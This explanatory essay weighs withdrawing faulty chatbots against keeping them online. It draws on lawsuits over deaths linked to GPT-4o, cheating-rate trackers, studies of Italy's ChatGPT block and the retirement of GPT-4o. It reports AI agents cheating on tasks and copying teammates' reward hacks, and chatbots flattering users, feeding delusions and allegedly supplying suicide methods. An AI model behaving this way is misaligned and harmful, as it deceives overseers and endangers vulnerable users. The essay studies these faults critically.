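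An outside test also points to rapid progress, at least at some companies. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of cheating in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), but the fall is probably real. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they are also larger, which may explain part of the difference.

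Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

One current model cheats nearly 80 times as often as another on the same test, so an industry-wide trend is a poor guide to any particular product. A developer whose agents cheat in more than half of runs can't say that everyone has the problem. But its promise of a quick repair is more believable than it would have been a year earlier, because another company has already got the rate below 1%.

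Gray Swan lists a sycophancy score of 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but a score from one date doesn't show whether sycophancy is rising or falling. Newer versions are also not always better, since GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two respects.

### Why some faults persist

Developers could make hallucinations much rarer now by having their chatbots refuse to answer whenever they are unsure. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at Microsoft, didn't want to do this. In remarks that Willison quotes, he said that clamping down on hallucinations is possible but makes the chatbot "super-boring" because it answers "I don't know" all the time. NewsGuard recorded a fall in non-responses from 31% to zero, which suggests that other developers made a similar choice.

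Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right can therefore expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from answering "I don't know". If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the expected score for guessing would be 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and "I don't know" would score better.

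The same scoring distorts the choice between models. If one model gets 70 questions out of 100 right and 30 wrong, while another gets 65 right and 5 wrong and declines to answer the other 30, the usual score puts the first model ahead, although it makes six times as many false statements. Developers that compete for high scores will tend to train and release models like the first. The fault lies in the incentives as much as in the technology, so better engineering wouldn't remove it while the scoring stays the same. It could be corrected fairly quickly if the people who run the leading tests changed how they award points.

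New functions also bring new faults. NewsGuard attributes much of the rise in false claims to web search, because chatbots now draw on sites that propagandists set up partly to influence them. A chatbot that can change files can delete another team's work, which a chatbot that only talks can't do. In such cases the old fault may well be shrinking, but the product as a whole isn't necessarily getting safer.

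Cheating can also survive because agents copy it from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

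A low rate for a single agent is less reassuring when agents work in large groups. Suppose each of 256 agents has a 0.8% chance of starting to cheat by itself. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.992²⁵⁶, or about 87%, and the others can then copy it.

### Adding up the harm until the fault is gone

Even when a fault really is shrinking, the people it harms on the way down still count. Suppose a fault causes 1,000 bad outcomes a month and its rate halves every six months. If use stays constant, it will cause 500 a month after half a year and 250 a month after a year. Adding up all the future months gives

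$$\int_0^\infty 1000 \times 2^{-t/6}\,dt = \frac{1000 \times 6}{\ln 2} \approx 8{,}700.$$

That equals less than nine months of harm at the present rate, and half of it falls in the first six months.

Taking the chatbot offline for six months would prevent about 4,300 bad outcomes if engineers can repair the fault just as quickly without the public. But if the rate falls only because people are using the chatbot, the chatbot will come back with the same fault, still causing 1,000 bad outcomes a month, and the withdrawal will only have postponed the total of 8,700. The two main arguments for staying online are therefore in some tension. A developer that says the repair is coming anyway strengthens the case that a withdrawal would prevent harm, but if it says the repair depends on public use, it can't also assume that the improvement will happen whatever it decides.

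Growing use changes the total a lot. If the fault's rate halves every *H* months while use doubles every *D* months, the monthly harm after *t* months is

$$1000 \times 2^{\,t/D - t/H}.$$

If *D* is larger than *H*, the monthly harm still halves, but only every *HD*/(*D* − *H*) months. With *H* = 6 and *D* = 12, it halves every 12 months, which doubles the total harm. The table also includes a slower rate of repair, with *H* = 17, which the BBC's two results would imply if they were typical.

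| The fault's rate halves every | Use doubles every | Monthly harm | Future total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Never | Halves every 6 months | 8,700 |
| 6 months | 12 months | Halves every 12 months | 17,300 |
| 6 months | 6 months | Stays at 1,000 | No limit |
| 17 months | Never | Halves every 17 months | 24,500 |
| 17 months | 12 months | Rises by about 23% a year | No limit |

In the last row, the chatbot gets more reliable but harms more people every year. A developer can't show that harm is falling by citing a lower error rate unless it also reports how fast use is growing.

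Use can't double forever. If it doubles every six months for two years and then levels off, a fault whose rate halves every six months will cause 24,000 bad outcomes in those two years and another 8,700 afterwards, or about 32,700 in total. If the fault's rate stops falling before it reaches zero, the total keeps growing even with constant use. A fault that levels off at 50 bad outcomes a month, for example, adds 600 a year for as long as the chatbot runs.

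A rise in total harm isn't enough to justify taking the chatbot offline, because more users also means more people who benefit from it. If benefit and harm both grow in proportion to use, their ratio stays the same, and a falling error rate strengthens the case for keeping the chatbot online. That case can still weaken if people trust the chatbot with more serious matters as it improves, because each remaining error then does more damage.

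## The harm done while a known fault remains

The totals in the last calculation start from an invented 1,000 bad outcomes a month. People who want a faulty chatbot taken offline believe that the real outcomes include deaths. Their case has four premises:

1. The fault causes serious harm.
2. The developer knows about it.
3. The people who suffer the harm didn't agree to bear the risk.
4. Measures short of withdrawal don't suffice.

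Protecting people justifies a withdrawal only if the fault harms them and no narrower measure would prevent that harm. The developer's knowledge and the victims' lack of consent add a moral claim that a company may not knowingly impose a serious risk on people who haven't accepted it, even if many others benefit. Someone who rejects that claim and only weighs total good against total harm can drop premises 2 and 3, but must then count what users lose when the chatbot is taken down.

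### Calls for a recall

In the spring of 2023, technologists proposed a six-month pause in AI research. Sutcliffe (2023), in *Large language models don't need a pause on research*, called for "an immediate product recall" instead. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit, published the article without endorsing it. Sutcliffe argued that chatbots were faulty products that companies should never have released and should take down until they could prove them safe. A coalition of citizens, academics, regulators and businesses would then agree on what was acceptable before the products returned. Sutcliffe expected the recall to be cheap because three AI companies would only have to switch off software that was earning them nothing, whereas Toyota spent $3.2 billion recalling 8.1 million cars.

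The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks. Toyota knew that the gas pedal could stick in the floor mat, and could give each owner a safe car back. Hallucination has no such fix, so the chatbot recall would last until the coalition agreed on a tolerable error rate. Sutcliffe also relied mostly on a talk about what language models might do to society, and named few people the models had already hurt.

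Chirag Shah, who teaches information science at the University of Washington, argues on economic grounds in *Ship It, Then Apologize* (2026) that companies release models too early because the reward for being first is larger than the cost of pulling back later, and other people pay most of that cost. The main example is Anthropic's Fable 5, which went offline in June 2026, three days after its release, on an order from the US government. Businesses that had built products on it needed a replacement within days, and some subscribers couldn't easily get a refund.

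But the withdrawal caused those losses, not anything the model did to its users, so they count against sudden shutdowns as much as against hasty releases. Shah therefore asks for slower, staged releases and for products that can be switched off without stranding the people who depend on them. The point about consent, that the users had no say in either decision, is the part that applies to the case for withdrawal.

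### Who agreed to the risk

Developers warn users that chatbots make mistakes. Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice’s Broom* argues that such a warning isn't enough for consent if the user misunderstands how the system works. People who speak fluently about a subject usually know it, so a chatbot's polished prose encourages users to trust it more than they should.

This argument is convincing for a newcomer, but less so for an adult who has used ChatGPT for three years and often caught it in errors. Even that adult has accepted only the faults they know about, and someone who knows that a chatbot gets dates wrong may not know that its safeguards may weaken during a long conversation about suicide.

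Some users can't give meaningful consent, such as young children or people having a psychotic episode. Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and represents several plaintiffs, accuses OpenAI of "treating the general public like guinea pigs" (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The group's clients include the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. If the problem is that children can't consent, however, the natural remedy is to keep children out.

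Warnings and age limits do not secure the consent of people who never use a chatbot but may be harmed by it. In December, Fortune (2025) reported the first lawsuit over a chatbot's alleged role in a homicide, filed after a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother and himself.

A larger case followed a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to the authorities, an 18-year-old killed eight people, including her mother and half-brother, and then herself. According to one of the lawsuits covered in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months before the shooting. OpenAI closed the account but didn't tell the police, and the suspect opened a second one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting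 the police.

Seven families sued in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. They allege that the company's public-relations side overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this. The case is strong on consent but weak on premise 4. If the allegations are true, OpenAI should have called the police, but it could have done so without taking ChatGPT offline.

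### Aaronson's threshold

Scott Aaronson had argued for leaving the chatbots up two months before Sutcliffe's article, in his February 2023 essay *Should GPT exist?* He is a computer scientist and was then working with OpenAI on ways to detect AI-written text. The essay appeared days after Bing's chatbot had declared its love to a reporter. A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and as far as Aaronson knew, the death toll was zero. He asked whether curiosity and wonder shouldn't outweigh fear until some concrete harm reached "0.001% of what we accept in cars, power saws, and toasters".

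Aaronson also warned that if critics call every rude or mistaken answer a dangerous failure and demand the model's removal, the public will learn to ignore them. He wanted to reserve such terms for cases where a chatbot harms someone or helps someone commit fraud or spread propaganda. He suspected some critics of contempt for ordinary users, since they held that experts could see through a "glorified autocomplete" but the public could not. He recalled the campaigns against nuclear power, which he thought did great damage in the name of safety by increasing the use of fossil fuels.

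Taken literally, Aaronson's threshold of 0.001% of road deaths is very low. About 1.2 million people a year die on the world's roads, so the threshold would be 12 deaths. For the United States, with about 40,000 road deaths a year, it would be less than one. Aaronson clearly meant the number loosely, but even a threshold ten times higher would be only 120 deaths a year worldwide. A fairly small number of deaths would therefore end the presumption in the chatbot's favour. The chatbot could still stay online, but its defenders would have to argue from its benefits instead of the absence of victims.

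The figure of zero was later disputed. In November 2025 alone, plaintiffs filed suits over four deaths they blame on ChatGPT. Whether the threshold has been crossed depends on how many such claims are true.

The warning about crying wolf has held up better, but not completely. Bing's declarations of love did little harm, and people who treated them as a catastrophe were wrong about that episode. But the declarations occurred in long sessions, and OpenAI later had to repair safeguards that failed in long conversations. An incident that does little harm can be an early sign of a fault that is dangerous to other users. Critics can worry about such a fault without thinking that ordinary people are fools, because if only one user in 100,000 is vulnerable to it, that is still 8,000 people on a service with 800 million users.

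### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model. Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first wrongful-death case over the model after their son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* also include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, helped him write a note, and advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt. Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that their son mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The Raines say that OpenAI still let the conversations continue because it put engagement ahead of safety.

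OpenAI published its first public response, *Helping people when they need it most*, on the day the Raines sued. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT could give answers that went against its safeguards, and said it was working to keep the safeguards reliable in long conversations. It had also found that its filters sometimes failed to block content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity. This is good evidence for premise 2 from August 2025 onwards, because the company itself described the fault.

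OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing, calling the death a tragedy but "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that the chatbot directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Both sides' counts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between.

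Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four had died by suicide, and the other three describe delusions or other psychological harm. The suits' central allegation, reported in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025), is that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. One plaintiff, Allan Brooks of Ontario, says he had no history of mental illness and used ChatGPT as an ordinary tool for more than two years before it changed and drew him into delusions. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was studying the filings.

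In their request to have the cases handled together, the plaintiffs' lawyers object to specific design features: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, flattery that mirrors the user's emotions, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Users like most of these features. If the plaintiffs are right, the fault is in the design itself, not an occasional malfunction, and OpenAI would have to change what makes the chatbot pleasant to talk to in order to repair it.

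Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, makes the most detailed claim about testing. In Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, his lawyers allege that Altman overruled the safety team and squeezed months of safety testing into one week. They quote an employee as saying that colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". A one-week test would be a serious failing, but several months of testing might have missed this harm too, because Adam Raine used ChatGPT for about seven months before he died.

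The dates affect the argument that OpenAI knew of the fault. Raine's death and Lines's attempt came before OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o at the end of April 2025, so the claims in those two cases depend largely on what OpenAI knew from its own tests and monitoring. The four people in the November suits died that summer, after OpenAI had publicly admitted that GPT-4o had become too flattering and said it had undone the change. The plaintiffs answer that the model was still dangerously sycophantic.

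### What the courts have decided

Courts have so far dealt mainly with whether and where these cases should proceed. The earliest important ruling concerned another company, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued it and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The companies had claimed free speech protection, but the judge found they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech (Brittain, 2025). Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court will not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

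In February 2026 a California judge combined 12 cases against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding. According to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), OpenAI supported this, while the Raines and the bank suing over the Greenwich killing opposed it. The judge found the cases complex enough to handle together and paused them until a coordination judge took over, without ruling on whether the allegations are true.

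Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a separate federal case over the Greenwich deaths, because the state proceedings wouldn't resolve all of its claims.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. A state may be able to win on that point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so even a complete victory for the states might leave premise 1 unsettled in the cases that matter most.

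OpenAI has also contested premise 2 as it applies to individual users. A woman sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answered that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer can know that its safeguards sometimes fail without knowing which user they will fail with next. This is a reasonable defence against a claim that it should have warned the police about one person, but a weak response to a demand that it repair or withdraw the product.

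### When the cause is easy to trace

False answers can sometimes be traced easily to a chatbot. In a man's injury suit against the airline Avianca, his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone could look up the decisions and see that they didn't exist, so the source of the error was clear. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York still held the lawyers responsible and fined them $5,000, because checking citations is part of their job.

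Harm from medical advice is harder to trace. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa, which within days was giving weight-loss tips to people with eating disorders. The association shut it down. The bad advice is well documented, but its effect on any particular user is not. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a 2026 case in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. If they can show that she followed the schedule, doctors can explain much of what stopping the medicine does.

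Suicide has many causes, and a chat log can't show what would have happened without the chat. According to his own complaint, Lines was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024 and had a manic episode on a flight in February 2025. Three weeks later he told GPT-4o that he believed he was "the son of man". When he worried that he was "just in a crazy delusion", it replied that doubt was "part of the journey". That answer was plainly bad and may well have made a crisis worse, but GPT-4o may not have started the episode, and the log alone can't show how much difference a better answer would have made.

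### What the figure of 0.15% measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

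These are estimates of exposure. They include people who were already suicidal when they opened ChatGPT, people it helped, and people it harmed, without separating these groups.

The estimate is also uncertain, because OpenAI's detection system raises some false alarms in catching most real cases. Suppose that 0.1% of users have such conversations and the system finds 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags just 0.07% of everyone else, it will flag 0.15% of users in total, and nearly half of them will be false alarms. The estimate could also be too low if the system misses many real cases. OpenAI says its numbers may change materially as its methods improve.

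A large number of deaths among users wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused them either. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users die at the same rate, about 72,000 of them will die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot has no effect. Many of them will have talked to it in their last weeks because so many people use it. If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 10%, it would cause or prevent 7,200 deaths a year. Individual stories can't show whether it raises the rate, lowers it or has no effect.

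### What would show causation

The cleanest method is a randomised trial. Researchers would assign people by lot to use a chatbot or not, so that the two groups were otherwise alike, and compare what happened to them. For deaths, the groups would have to be enormous. Let *R* be the death rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the trial needs a total number of deaths of about

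$$D = \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln R)^2} \approx \frac{31.4}{(\ln R)^2}.$$

If the chatbot doubled the suicide rate, the trial would have to record about 65 suicides to detect the effect, which would mean following roughly 480,000 people for a year. If it raised the rate by 10%, the trial would have to record about 3,450 suicides and follow more than 36 million people. Giving people in crisis a chatbot that the researchers believed to be dangerous would also be indefensible.

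Researchers can run trials that measure milder outcomes, such as loneliness. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But the participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether ChatGPT left people better or worse off.

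Researchers at Dartmouth College did include such a group in a trial published the same year. They gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, while another 104 waited. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group, where depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among participants with depression. The team had built Therabot for therapy and monitored its conversations, so the result doesn't apply to GPT-4o. But it is evidence against the idea that talking to a chatbot about distress is harmful in itself.

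Evidence of harm comes mostly from case records. Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the files of nearly 54,000 patients and found a few dozen whose notes suggested that a chatbot had made their condition worse, often by feeding delusions. These records are useful because clinicians wrote them for treatment, not for a lawsuit. However, they leave out people who never told their doctor about a chatbot, and they can't show how the patients would have fared without one.

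Researchers can estimate the effect of fully withdrawing a faulty chatbot by comparing it with no chatbot at all, and the harm done by the fault itself by comparing it with a repaired version. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions, because a chatbot could do more good than harm overall and still cause deaths that a repair would prevent.

Developers are well placed to make the second comparison. When a repair is ready, they could choose at random which users get it first and compare how often people in each group show signs of a worsening crisis. With the users' permission, researchers could add hospital records. Everyone would get the repair within a few weeks, so the study would not keep anyone on the flawed version longer than a gradual release would.

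### Whether lesser measures suffice

OpenAI responded to the lawsuits by restricting and repairing ChatGPT while it stayed online. In September 2025 it began sending some sensitive conversations to slower reasoning models, which it said apply its safety rules more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way to add trusted contacts. Later, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which carry context from one conversation to the next so that ChatGPT can detect danger that builds gradually.

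An October update to GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default, scored much higher than the August version on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% on difficult mental-health conversations and from 51% to 98% on conversations about emotional reliance. In a separate test on suicide and self-harm, it rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so ordinary users would have received bad answers less often than the August scores suggest.

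The company estimates that unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real use. It didn't publish the rate from which they fell, so it's hard to tell how many people still get bad answers. If 10% of the 1.2 million people had been getting a bad answer each week, a 65% fall would leave 42,000 a week. If only 0.1% had been, the same fall would leave 420. Clinicians who rated the answers also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a bad answer is open to some dispute.

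Still, if OpenAI's estimate is roughly right, a fall of that size within about two months is strong evidence against premise 4 for ChatGPT as a whole. The same results support withdrawing GPT-4o. Clinicians judged that the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Yet paying users could still choose GPT-4o, which OpenAI didn't retire until February 2026.

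OpenAI partly addressed the danger by redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models. Redirection protects a user only if the system detects the danger in time, and the company had already admitted that its filters sometimes underestimated it. Outsiders can't tell whether redirection was enough without knowing how many dangerous conversations the system missed. But if OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o in October 2025, people in crisis would still have had a chatbot to talk to, one that was safer by the company's own measurements.

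## The harm done by taking a chatbot away

Withdrawing GPT-4o would have left users with a safer model in the same app, but few other withdrawals would. Users lose the chatbot's help, and anyone who has built habits or software around it has to start again. Some users will move to a rival, which may be worse. A developer that sees a competitor lose its product after admitting a fault may search less hard for faults in its own.

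### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

The best evidence on lost benefits comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023 after an order from the country's privacy regulator. The block came without warning and was unrelated to how well Italians were working, so economists could treat it as a natural experiment. They compared the change in Italians' work with the change over the same period in nearby countries that still had ChatGPT.

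The first result came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It reported that Italian output, measured by the publication of finished versions of programs, fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. Only about 2.4% of users with a listed employer or organisation published a finished version on a given day, and the block cut that by 1.2 percentage points. There was no significant change in broader measures of work, or among users with no listed affiliation.

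A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the output of more than 36,000 GitHub users in the four workdays before the block and the four after it. This time they found no significant overall effect, though the margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 4% in the chance that a user produced something on a given day. The clearest loss was in closing "issues", which means marking a reported bug or request as dealt with. About 1.4% of users did this on a typical day, and the block lowered that figure by nearly a third.

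Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. For two business days they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing novices down. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They can't rule out that ChatGPT was a distraction. If wrong answers were the cause, some of the help that users lose when a chatbot is taken down only seemed useful because they had missed its errors.

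Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about novices. They tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, the four weeks of the block, and four weeks after it. They measured productivity by counting new projects, code changes and requests to merge code, and found that it fell by 6.4% in Italy during the block. Among the newest quarter of users it fell by 15.2% and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users showed no significant loss.

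Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their own largest weekly loss, 7.9%, came in the first week. The losses in the next three weeks were 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%, and only the first week's is clearly distinguishable from chance. The two teams also used different comparison countries and defined novices differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky included everyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, about half their sample. A modest overall loss seems likely, but it is unclear from these studies who bore it.

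Many Italians also got round the block. On a 0-to-100 index of Google searches, interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, was about 52 points higher than expected on the first working day. Kreitmeir and Raschky treat their estimates as a lower bound for this reason. A VPN wouldn't help if a developer switched off a hosted model everywhere, so a full withdrawal could harm users more than the Italian block did.

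### Investors and analysts

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) matched 228 Italian companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe to study how Italy's block of ChatGPT affected share prices. Italian firms in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as information and professional services, lost around 9% of their value relative to less exposed ones during the block. The Italian market as a whole didn't move significantly, and the exposed firms' shares didn't rebound notably in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

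The 9% can't be the value of four weeks' lost work. Suppose a company is worth 15 times its annual profit. If it lost *all* its profit for four weeks, its value should fall by about

$$\frac{4}{52}\times\frac{1}{15}\approx 0.5\%.$$

Investors must have been reacting mostly to something else, perhaps the prospect of years of stricter regulation, which Bertomeu and colleagues suggest as a reason for the missing rebound. The figure may therefore be of some use in estimating the harm done by an unpredictable regulator, but not much use in estimating the harm of a month without a chatbot.

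Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues have more direct evidence on financial analysts. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company, so that news about the company affected both groups. During the block, the analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely, relative to those abroad, to issue a forecast in a given month. The sample was small: 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), adds that forecasts became less accurate and that the effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-written. The second finding makes it more plausible that losing ChatGPT was the cause.

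This evidence doesn't fully show what people lose when a chatbot is taken away. ChatGPT was four months old when the block began. Its users had fewer alternatives then than they have now, but they have since had three more years to come to depend on it. No one measured what the block prevented, such as false answers that Italians would otherwise have received.

### How OpenAI removed GPT-4o, twice

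A person can depend on a particular chatbot even if another could help them do the same work, because switching may take weeks of adjustment. Some users felt strongly about losing GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

Users protested at once under the hashtag #keep4o, and Sam Altman relented within days. He first promised, in messages that Willison collected, to bring the model back for subscribers while the company watched how many people used it. On 12 August Altman announced that the model was back for all paying users, and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model again. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman said that suddenly withdrawing models people relied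 on in their work had been a mistake.

OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice of the second removal, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their projects and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It added that newer models now offered more control over tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

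The 0.1% figure makes demand for GPT-4o look smaller than it was. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. If one user in 20 was paying, 0.1% of all users was 2% of those who had the choice. That 0.1% may also have been hundreds of thousands of people.

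Software developers could still access a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs use its models. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The latest remaining fixed version dated from November 2024, so a business that had tuned its product to the newer behaviour still had to rebuild it.

Two weeks is hardly "plenty of notice" for that. But when a fault is dangerous, every extra week of notice exposes people to it. A developer can reduce this conflict by closing the model to new users immediately and giving existing users a date when their access will end. Businesses that lost Fable 5 in June 2026 had no notice period.

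### Is attachment a reason to keep a model?

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts about users' rights were more likely than others to complain about losing the choice of model, which suggests that the way OpenAI made the change caused part of the anger.

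Wu collected 61,846 posts with the protest's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from only 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. The posts show why committed supporters wanted the model, but not how common such feelings were. Platformer reported that Altman said few users had intense relationships with a particular model.

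One argument is that users' attachment to a model is a reason to keep it. Their grief at losing a chatbot is real, and adults can judge for themselves what comforts them. OpenAI also encouraged people to build routines around GPT-4o by making it the default for over a year. Removing a model suddenly may do the most harm to the isolated users the removal is supposed to protect.

The other answer is that users' attachment is a symptom of the fault. People whom a model has flattered for months will ask for more, so their protests are poor evidence that the model was good for them. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" expressed this view harshly in a post that Wu quotes, calling GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoping that it "dies soon".

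Protesters often said that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, provide limited evidence on this claim. They ran GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about distress and companionship, five times each, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 answers. Average empathy scores were nearly identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini scored higher on recognising a crisis, at 9.20 against 8.41. Early in a conversation with a self-harming minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6, whereas GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

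Losing the model they loved could therefore make a user safer. But the newer model gave riskier advice, especially about panic attacks, where it scored 7.64 for advice safety against GPT-4o's 9.68. An automated judge may also miss the qualities people meant by "warm", such as rhythm or humour, and scripted conversations don't reproduce a year of shared history with the model.

Attachment to a chatbot is probably harmless for some people and harmful for others, but the two cases need not lead to opposite decisions. Both groups have a claim to time and help in moving off the chatbot, since an overnight cutoff is risky even for people whose attachment is harmful. Attachment alone does not oblige the company to run the model forever.

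### Where the users go

A withdrawal prevents only the harm that users wouldn't meet somewhere else. This is the counterfactual: what would happen to them if the model were not available. Let *s* be the share of its use that moves to a substitute, and *r* the substitute's rate of harm divided by the withdrawn model's rate. The share of harm that the withdrawal prevents is then

$$1 - s\,r.$$

| Share of use that moves | Substitute half as harmful | Equally harmful | One and a half times as harmful |
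|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% prevented | 50% prevented | 25% prevented |
| 80% | 60% prevented | 20% prevented | 20% more harm |
| 100% | 50% prevented | None prevented | 50% more harm |

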